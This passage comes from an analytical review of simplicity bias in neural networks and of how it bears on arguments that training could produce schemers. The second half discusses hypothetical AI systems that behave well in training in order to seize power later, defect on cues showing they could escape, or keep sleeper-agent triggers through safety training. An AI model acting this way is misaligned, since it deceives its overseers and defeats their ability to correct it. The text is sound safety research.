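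An 80-symbol program without error correction has λ = 80/2 = 40. A 100-symbol program that protects 60 of its symbols by majority vote has λ = 40/2 + 60/4 = 35, so with enough data Bayesian learning favors the longer program. Simplicity in this sense includes robustness, which requires extra running time. Nobody knows whether ordinary neural network training has the same bias.

### Description length

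Description length has the most direct experimental support as a predictor of what a network will rely on. As a formula, the total length that Marty and colleagues expect a learner to minimize is

L(p) + N × (excess bits per label)

where L(p) is the length of rule p in bits and N is the number of training examples. Suppose that a rule based on color takes 200 bits and wastes 0.5 bits per label, while a rule based on shape takes 2,000 bits and wastes 0.1. Color gives the shorter total up to N = 4,500, and shape does after that.

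They tested this with handwritten digits that a network had to sort into small and large. The digit's color and a watermark at the edge of the image also gave clues. For each version of the task, they calculated the number of examples at which the preferred clue should change, then trained networks on data sets of many sizes. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. Making the color less reliable led networks to switch to shape sooner, and adding more watermark patterns to memorize delayed the switch from shape to watermarks. The networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden change.

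More data made the learned rule less robust when it led the network to switch to watermarks. Each part of the training data had its own set of watermark patterns, so a network that used them could fail on data from elsewhere. With a medium-sized data set, the network relied on the digit's shape because the watermarks were too complex to learn from that amount of data.

To measure L(p), Marty and colleagues trained the same kind of network on growing amounts of data in which only one clue was informative. They added up the extra loss on each new batch until the network had learned the clue. By this measure, a rule is short if that particular learner picks it up from few examples, so a new architecture or optimizer can change its length. These results therefore don't show that networks prefer short programs in any fixed language.

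That is nearly circular, but the prediction could still have failed. The researchers measured each clue alone and predicted what would happen when the clues competed. If learning the color had stopped networks from ever learning the shape, for example, the predicted switch would not have occurred. They cite 2023 work by Micah Goldblum and others on Kolmogorov complexity and inductive bias to support their assumption that learning algorithms act like optimal compressors.

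A more ambitious idea is that deep learning is a kind of program synthesis, a search for short programs built from simple, reusable parts. Some trained networks contain such parts. Small transformers that learn addition modulo 113 can place each number on a circle and add the angles. In one image classifier, a detector for dog heads combines detectors for eyes, snouts and fur. These cases show that training can find compact algorithms, but not that it generally favors the shortest ones.

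It is also unclear how to define the length of a network's program. A lookup table and the method with angles give the same answers for all 113² pairs of numbers, so the length would have to depend on the mechanism, not just the function. But weights can change gradually from one mechanism to the other, with no obvious point where the program changes. Supporters hope that singular learning theory can help, since λ falls when part of a network stops mattering. The identity function also shows that the programs would have to be written in terms of the network's own operations, where copying each bit can be a separate step.

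### The case against a single measure

LSTMs and transformers showed opposite strengths on a pair of parity tasks, which is the best evidence that no fixed ranking works everywhere. Peleg and Hein's results show that starting weights and optimizers matter too. On this view, each measure describes only some combinations of architecture, data and training method, so looking for a universal one is a mistake.

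Because the scope of each measure can shift, its supporters have to say in advance where it should work. They might say, for example, that prior probability will predict the outcome when labels are clean and there are thousands of examples.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as one measure. The evidence is against a single ranking of functions that holds for every network. But −log₂ P(f) and the description length that Marty and colleagues measure can each rank functions differently for different networks, and one measure of this kind may still work across most architectures. Prior probability is the best-tested candidate, but it needs a correction for the optimizer, at least when data are scarce or noisy.

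### Experiments that would separate the views

The views predict different effects when researchers change one part of the setup and ask which of two solutions training prefers.

| View | New optimizer | Ten times the data, equal fit | New architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | Little effect | No change in the odds | Can reverse the ranking |
| Learning coefficient | Little effect | Odds multiply by 10^(difference in λ) | Can reverse the ranking |
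| Description length, fixed language | No effect | No change in the odds | No effect |
| Description length, measured by the learner | Can reverse the ranking | No change in the odds | Can reverse the ranking |
| No single measure | Can reverse the ranking | Depends on the setup | Can reverse the ranking |

The middle column suggests a test of error correction. Researchers could build two solutions that fit the data equally well and have equally long descriptions, but protect ten components of one with majority votes. If each protected component adds 1/4 to λ instead of 1/2, the two solutions differ in λ by 2.5. Under Bayesian sampling, the odds in favor of the protected solution should then rise about 300-fold with every tenfold increase in data. If prior probability or description length determined the odds instead, they should stay the same as data increases. Repeating the test with SGD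 would show whether ordinary training also favors the protected solution.

Noisy labels can test whether prior probability captures what training selects. Mingard and colleagues found poor agreement between SGD and random sampling when 20% of the labels were random, but they used one network and one noise level. If the agreement improves as researchers add more data with the same share of random labels, the optimizer's influence may be limited to small data sets. If it doesn't, the prior can't be the main explanation for what training selects on noisy data, even with more data.

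Researchers could measure each clue's description length with networks trained by SGD, then use those lengths to predict when networks trained by Adam will switch clues. They could do the same across architectures, measuring with a convolutional network and predicting for a transformer. If lengths measured on one learner predict another learner's switches as well as that learner's own lengths do, the two share a ranking of the clues. If only a learner's own lengths work, the same method of measurement applies to each learner, but they rank the clues differently.

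## What follows for arguments about the goals that training selects?

Some researchers use simplicity bias to predict which goals a capable AI system would acquire. Their main worry is a schemer, a hypothetical AI that behaves well in training as a strategy for gaining power later. In training, a schemer can behave exactly like an AI with the goal its designers intended. The training data therefore can't determine which of the two emerges, just as 64 training examples can't determine which of 2⁶⁴ functions a network learns. If training favors simple solutions, the outcome depends partly on which of the two is simpler.

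### The argument step by step

Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, pictures an advanced model as a world model, which holds its knowledge, an optimization procedure, which finds ways to achieve a goal, and the goal itself. The argument then has five steps:

1. A capable model with almost any long-term goal would behave well in training, because good behavior lets it survive until it can pursue that goal freely.
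2. A schemer can therefore have any of a huge number of goals, including very simple ones. An aligned model must have the intended goal, or a goal that reliably leads it to do what the designers want.
3. All models that do well on hard tasks need about the same world model and optimization procedure, so they differ in complexity only through their goals.
4. Training favors simple models.
5. Training therefore favors schemers, and the advantage grows with the complexity of the intended goal.

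Hubinger makes this argument for a world in which training reaches much the same solution whatever path it takes. As evidence for such a world, he cites Mingard and colleagues' finding that SGD closely matches random sampling, but the match fails with noisy labels and scarce data, so the evidence is mixed. If the path does matter, Hubinger separately argues that turning one of the model's existing goals into a long-term goal is a small change that quickly improves performance.

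Carlsmith (2023), in *Simplicity arguments*, separates this reasoning from the counting argument that often accompanies it. The counting argument is that more goals lead to scheming than to alignment, while the simplicity argument is that the simplest goal that leads to scheming is simpler than the intended one. The two are connected because a larger set of goals that lead to scheming is more likely to include a very simple one. For example, if a million goals sit at random places in a long numbered list, the position number of the earliest will be roughly 20 bits shorter than that of a single goal placed at random.

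The conclusion also depends on what goal the designers intend. "Act in accordance with human values" may be very complex, but Carlsmith points out that a model trained to collect gold coins has a simple intended goal, so a schemer's goal could not be much simpler.

### Three meanings of "simple"

Carlsmith finds discussions of this topic "often problematically vague" and distinguishes three senses of the word.

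*Rewriting simplicity* is the length of the network's algorithm when rewritten as a program in a language such as Python. Hubinger mostly uses this sense, which is close to Kolmogorov complexity and therefore depends on the language. By Carlsmith's estimate below, the goals differ by only about 50 bits, far too few for the invariance theorem to guarantee that their order stays the same across languages.

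*Parameter simplicity* measures an algorithm by the number of weights the network uses to encode it. Carlsmith mostly uses this sense because weights are a resource that is actually limited during training. An algorithm that needs fewer weights leaves more for other tasks, which can raise the model's reward. He leaves open how to count the weights in use.

In the third sense, which Carlsmith calls trivial simplicity, "simple" just means "probable". Suppose a town has one murderer, who is equally likely to be any of a thousand people. "The murderer is a man" is then simpler than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" only because it covers more suspects. If step 4 uses this sense, it is true by definition, and we would need to know how probable schemers are before we could call them simple.

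Carlsmith suspects that the bound on P(f) has a similar flaw, because the coding argument behind it works for any distribution. The bound still has some content, since a short program can specify how to draw weights at random, but its constant makes it far too loose to rank two goals that differ by 50 bits.

He also points out that the usual explanation for simplicity bias, that real-world patterns tend to be simple, doesn't carry over easily to goals. There is no true goal that a simple goal would be more likely to match, so any bias towards simple goals would have to be a side effect.

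### How much simpler is a schemer's goal?

Carlsmith estimates the difference in weights. Suppose that a language model has a trillion weights, and that 1% of them encode at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. These concepts then take at most a million weights each on average. A schemer whose goal took a single weight would save at most 999,999 weights, or about a millionth of the network. (The limit applies to the average, so honesty itself could take more.)

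Even this saving is unrealistic, because a schemer needs the concept of honesty anyway in order to behave honestly in training. The comparison should count the extra bits needed to turn a concept into a goal once the model has it. We can picture this as a "pointer", an instruction to pursue whatever concept sits at a given place in the world model. If "pleasure" is number 15 on the model's list of concepts and "wabi-sabi", the Japanese appreciation of imperfect things, is number 125,355, their positions take 4 and 17 bits to write. Pointing at wabi-sabi then takes 13 more bits than pointing at pleasure, however complex the concept itself is.

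If the world model contains 2⁵⁰ concepts (about 10¹⁵), 50 bits are enough to give each one its own number. At one weight per bit, an aligned model with a typical pointer would need at most about 50 more weights than a schemer, or one twenty-billionth of the network's weights. Carlsmith concludes that schemers probably can have simpler goals, but that the difference may be very small.

Additional weights elsewhere in the model could also easily cancel out a saving of fifty weights. A schemer has to reason about why reward is useful and when to defect, and Carlsmith suggests that this could take additional weights. Hubinger argues that the model does this reasoning as it runs, using the same planning machinery that every capable model has, so it takes time but no extra weights. That holds only if real networks keep their goals separate from their planning machinery.

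Strong selection for simple goals also leads to an odd prediction. If "maximize hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, training a model to collect gold coins should produce a schemer whose goal is to maximize hydrogen. Carlsmith doubts this. One could reply that concepts that matter during training become simpler to specify, but that would also apply to the intended goal and reward, which matter a great deal during training. And if training kept replacing goals with simpler ones, a schemer could not protect its goal by behaving well, which removes a reason to scheme.

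### What 50 bits are worth

Whether 50 bits is a small difference depends on how complexity affects what training selects. If each extra bit halves a solution's probability, a schemer that is 50 bits simpler is 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) times as likely. If the probability falls as 2^(−αK), where K is the complexity in bits and α = 0.01, it is only about 1.4 times as likely. And if simplicity matters only because it frees weights for other tasks, the schemer gains only the reward that 50 extra weights add in a network of a trillion, which is probably too little to notice. According to Carlsmith, Hubinger assumes that training selects models in proportion to their simplicity. Carlsmith doesn't assume this, which is partly why he finds the argument weaker.

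Even a factor of 10¹⁵, or about 50 bits, can disappear if the two models fit the training data slightly differently. Under the description-length criterion that Marty and colleagues tested, a shorter rule saves its bits once, while a worse fit adds bits on every example. Over a million examples, 50 bits come to 0.00005 bits per example. A schemer could easily lose more than that by occasionally misjudging whether it was in training, and so could an aligned model by refusing to exploit grading mistakes for reward. Hubinger avoids this problem by assuming that both models perform perfectly, but in real training, small differences in performance may matter more than the length of the goal.

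### Is a rare switch a high-frequency function?

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject the simplicity argument altogether. They too find the word "simplicity" ambiguous and prefer to start from the biases that researchers have observed. Networks tend towards low-frequency functions, whose outputs change slowly as their inputs change. Belrose and Pope take this bias as evidence against scheming, because a schemer has to change its behavior dramatically when subtle cues show that it could escape.

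To test the objection, suppose that 20 input bits are cues and that a schemer misbehaves only when all 20 are 1. Its behavior is then the AND of the cues.

| Measure | AND of 20 cues | Copy of one cue |
|---|---|---|
| Average sensitivity | 0.00004 | 1 |
| Average frequency, weighted by coefficient size | 6.7 | 1 |
| Degree | 20 | 1 |

The many tiny coefficients barely affect average sensitivity, as with AND on seven bits, so by this measure the switch is almost as simple as never misbehaving. The second row defines a term's frequency as the number of inputs it multiplies. It weights each term by the absolute value of its coefficient, as the Fourier measure of Teney and colleagues does, so the tiny coefficients add up. The objection therefore works if "low-frequency" means low degree, but not if it means low average sensitivity.

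These scores are computed over every possible input. If no training example contains all 20 cues, the schemer's outputs on the training data match those of a model that never misbehaves, so a measure of only those outputs gives both models the same score. If every example lacks at least two cues, flipping any single bit of a training input still won't make the schemer misbehave.

The encoding matters here too, because cues that look subtle in the raw text may be obvious in a late layer. If a capable model already has an internal signal for "this is a test", a schemer's switch only has to copy that signal. Useful models also need to react sharply to small changes, since removing the word "not" from a request can reverse the correct response. A general bias against abrupt changes in output would make models worse at following instructions, so training has to overcome it at least in such cases.

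### What a parody about overfitting shows

Belrose and Pope also construct parallel arguments with the false conclusion that networks should always overfit. In their example, a network learned four-digit addition from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so 19,999^99,999,008 functions give the right answers on the training problems. Almost all of these functions are wrong on nearly all the other problems, yet the network generalized.

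This isn't because networks are unable to overfit. In another experiment they cite, researchers rewarded networks for mistakes on held-out data. These networks fitted their training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on a test where guessing gives 50%. The same kind of starting network reached 98.5% when trained with ordinary SGD.

The simplicity version of the parody is that training should favor overfitting, because an overfitting network can output a constant on every new problem, which is simpler than adding. Whether it is simpler depends on the measure. The memorizing function is far simpler by average sensitivity, which measures how often changing a single digit changes the output. Such a change always alters a sum but hardly ever alters the memorizing function's output. Addition is simpler by program length. It takes one line of code, while even the shortest program for the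 memorizing function has to specify which 992 problems get a correct answer, which takes about 18,000 bits if they were chosen at random. Addition is also simpler by degree, because a sum is a degree-1 polynomial in the digits.

The parody therefore defeats a simplicity argument based on average sensitivity, but not one based on program length, which correctly predicts that the network will learn to add. It also does not defeat Belrose and Pope's objection about frequency when complexity is measured by degree, since degree gives the right answer for addition and ranks the 20-cue switch as complex.

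### Counting functions and counting algorithms

In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, Hubinger agreed that counting functions gives the wrong answer, but replied that a proper counting argument counts algorithms. Many programs compute the same function, and a short program has more variants than a long one because it leaves more room for irrelevant bits. Among programs of exactly 10,000 bits, a rule that needs 500 bits leaves 9,500 free, so 2^9,500 programs implement it. Memorization that needs 5,000 bits leaves only 5,000 free, and some of those determine the answers to new problems. The rule therefore has 2^4,500 times as many programs, so counting programs predicts generalization.

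On this approach, an algorithm that needs k bits accounts for about 2^(−k) of all programs, so the counting argument and the simplicity argument become the same. Steven Byrnes, another commenter, called them "two sides of the same coin". Byrnes gave the example of a program that begins "the goal is" and then reads whatever random bits come next. This program is shorter than one that goes on to specify helpfulness, and it could end up with almost any goal.

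This corrects the argument's logic but doesn't determine which goals training selects. Suppose that pointers to 2⁵⁰ concepts take 50 bits each, that one concept in a thousand would produce a schemer if it were the model's goal, and that only one concept is the intended goal. Schemers then have a combined probability of 1/1,000, and the aligned model has a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, so schemers are about 10¹² times as likely. Now suppose that training makes the intended goal so prominent that its pointer takes only 5 bits. The aligned model's probability rises to 1/32, making it about 30 times as likely as all the schemers combined. The result reverses because the code changed, while the number of goals stayed almost the same.

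Belrose objected that it is unclear what "algorithm" means here. Hubinger seemed to assume that there is a definite fact about which algorithm a network implements, distinct from both its weights and its input-output function, and Belrose doubted this. The doubt is reasonable, because a network's weights can change gradually from implementing one mechanism to implementing another. Belrose also saw no reason to think that we can learn about gradient descent by counting programs.

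Hubinger answered that programs were only a convenient way to show the mistake in the parody. He would be happy to count settings of a network's actual weights, but thought nobody understood them well enough to do it. Belrose pointed to the mathematics of very wide networks and asked for an argument based on it. Hubinger welcomed the idea, but said it is hard to connect such low-level descriptions to something like deception. Both therefore accepted that a count should reflect how networks actually assign probability, and neither had done such a count for schemers.

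*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to explain the difficulty. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of the inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3 if we choose the chord's end points at random, 1/2 if we choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random inside the circle. "A random goal" is just as ambiguous until we say how training produces goals.

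A commenter replied that friendly goals would be rare in almost any reasonable space. The post's author answered that very few of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet natural selection made legs common. The commenter's point is a good reason not to expect friendly goals by luck. But selection can make a rare trait common, so the proportion of friendly goals in a space is not a reliable forecast of how often training would produce them.

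Rejecting these arguments doesn't show that scheming is unlikely. Belrose and Pope put its probability at perhaps 0.1% or less, but justifying that figure requires positive evidence about which goals training favors. The frequency argument provides that evidence only if degree is the right complexity measure.

### Speed as a rival criterion

Hubinger accepts that schemers do worse on speed. An aligned model can pursue its goal directly, while a schemer first has to work out that earning reward now will help it later. Speed and program length therefore favor different models, and the result depends on how we weigh them. One standard measure adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, so doubling the time adds one bit. A schemer whose program was 50 bits shorter but took twice as long would still have a 49-bit advantage. If the measure instead added one bit for every extra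 step, 50 extra steps would cancel the advantage.

Designers could try to penalize computation, but *Distillation of How likely is deceptive alignment* argues that the resulting models would perform too poorly to compete. Hubinger also expects speed to matter less in larger networks, because they have room for longer computations.

Speed can affect training in two ways. A penalty on long answers directly lowers a slow model's reward, and the number of layers sets a hard limit on how many steps a transformer can take before it produces its next token. Belrose and Pope argue that this limit makes scheming difficult, because scheming requires chains of if-then reasoning. The limit matters less for a model that writes out its reasoning, since it can spread the steps over many tokens.

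### Several motivations can earn the same reward

More recent work compares schemers with a wider range of alternatives. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) start from the idea that a motivation gains influence if it causes behavior that training rewards. They identify three kinds of motivation that could all earn close to the maximum reward. Fitness-seekers want reward itself, or something close to it, such as being deployed. Schemers want something that being deployed makes possible, such as long-term power. Kludges are collections of narrower drives that together produce well-rewarded behavior.

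Since reward can't separate the three, Mallen and Shlegeris turn to what they call implicit priors, which favor different motivations:

| Consideration | What it favors | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Fitness-seekers and schemers over kludges | One goal covers every situation |
| Counting | Schemers over fitness-seekers | Many long-term goals lead to scheming |
| Speed | Kludges over fitness-seekers, and both over schemers | Ready-made habits need less reasoning |
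| Disuse | Fitness-seekers over schemers | A schemer's other aims may wither if it only ever pursues reward |

What simplicity favors depends on whether we measure the goal alone or the whole network. A schemer's long-term goal may be very short to describe, but Mallen and Shlegeris note that a network would be simpler still without any circuitry for circumstances that never arise in training.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) suggests that training might also favor one broad goal over a kludge because a pattern that applies in many situations gets reinforced more often. Like the advantage that common features had in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, this one comes from frequency rather than a short description.

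Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) reports that the misalignment of current models increasingly resembles fitness-seeking, though it is still somewhat incoherent. That fits the rows for speed and disuse. But current models may also be too poor at long-term planning to benefit from scheming, in which case the observation is little evidence for or against any of these priors. The behavioral selection model leaves out how an AI might change its motivations by reflecting on them, as *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) acknowledges.

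### Experiments in which two goals fit

Researchers can study this kind of ambiguity by training a system where two goals earn the same reward, then testing it where the goals require different actions. In the best-known case, which a commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay recounts, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent went right instead of collecting it. Placing the coin at random in a couple of percent of the training episodes was enough to fix this.

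Going right is simpler than finding the coin by most measures, because the agent can ignore where the coin is. The result therefore supports simplicity bias in general without favoring one measure. The fix is a little more informative, because the agent could have kept going right and memorized the exceptions. In 100,000 episodes, 2% would be 2,000 exceptions, which would take 2,000 bits to memorize even at one bit each. A coin-finding rule that adds fewer bits than that is the shorter description. Description length therefore correctly predicts the change, though other measures might as well.

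Hubinger gives a similar example with images. He says that a network that has learned to separate blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another always follows color when the colors are swapped. But Marty and colleagues showed that networks can switch from color to shape with more data if color is the less reliable clue.

Hubinger also cites Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* experiments, in which researchers trained language models to misbehave when given a trigger. Later safety training removed the behavior from small models but not from large ones, and some of the large models continued to reason deceptively. This is good evidence that large networks can keep a behavior that depends on a rare trigger, and that any bias against such behavior is too weak to remove it. As critics in the same discussion objected, it isn't evidence that training would create the behavior unprompted, because the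 researchers had put it there.

None of these experiments used goals that the proposed measures rank in opposite orders. When a reader of the behavioral selection post asked about newer evidence on these priors, its author knew of very little and pointed to a project proposal for studying simplicity, speed and salience. A useful experiment would train a model on tasks where two goals earn equal reward, but one has a shorter description and the other needs fewer steps of reasoning. It would then test the model on tasks where the two goals lead to different actions.

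Such tests become harder to interpret as models become more capable. Mallen and Shlegeris describe "honest tests", in which developers credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. A model that wants only reward should accept, but an aligned model and a schemer that wants to be deployed should both refuse, so a refusal can't distinguish between those two.
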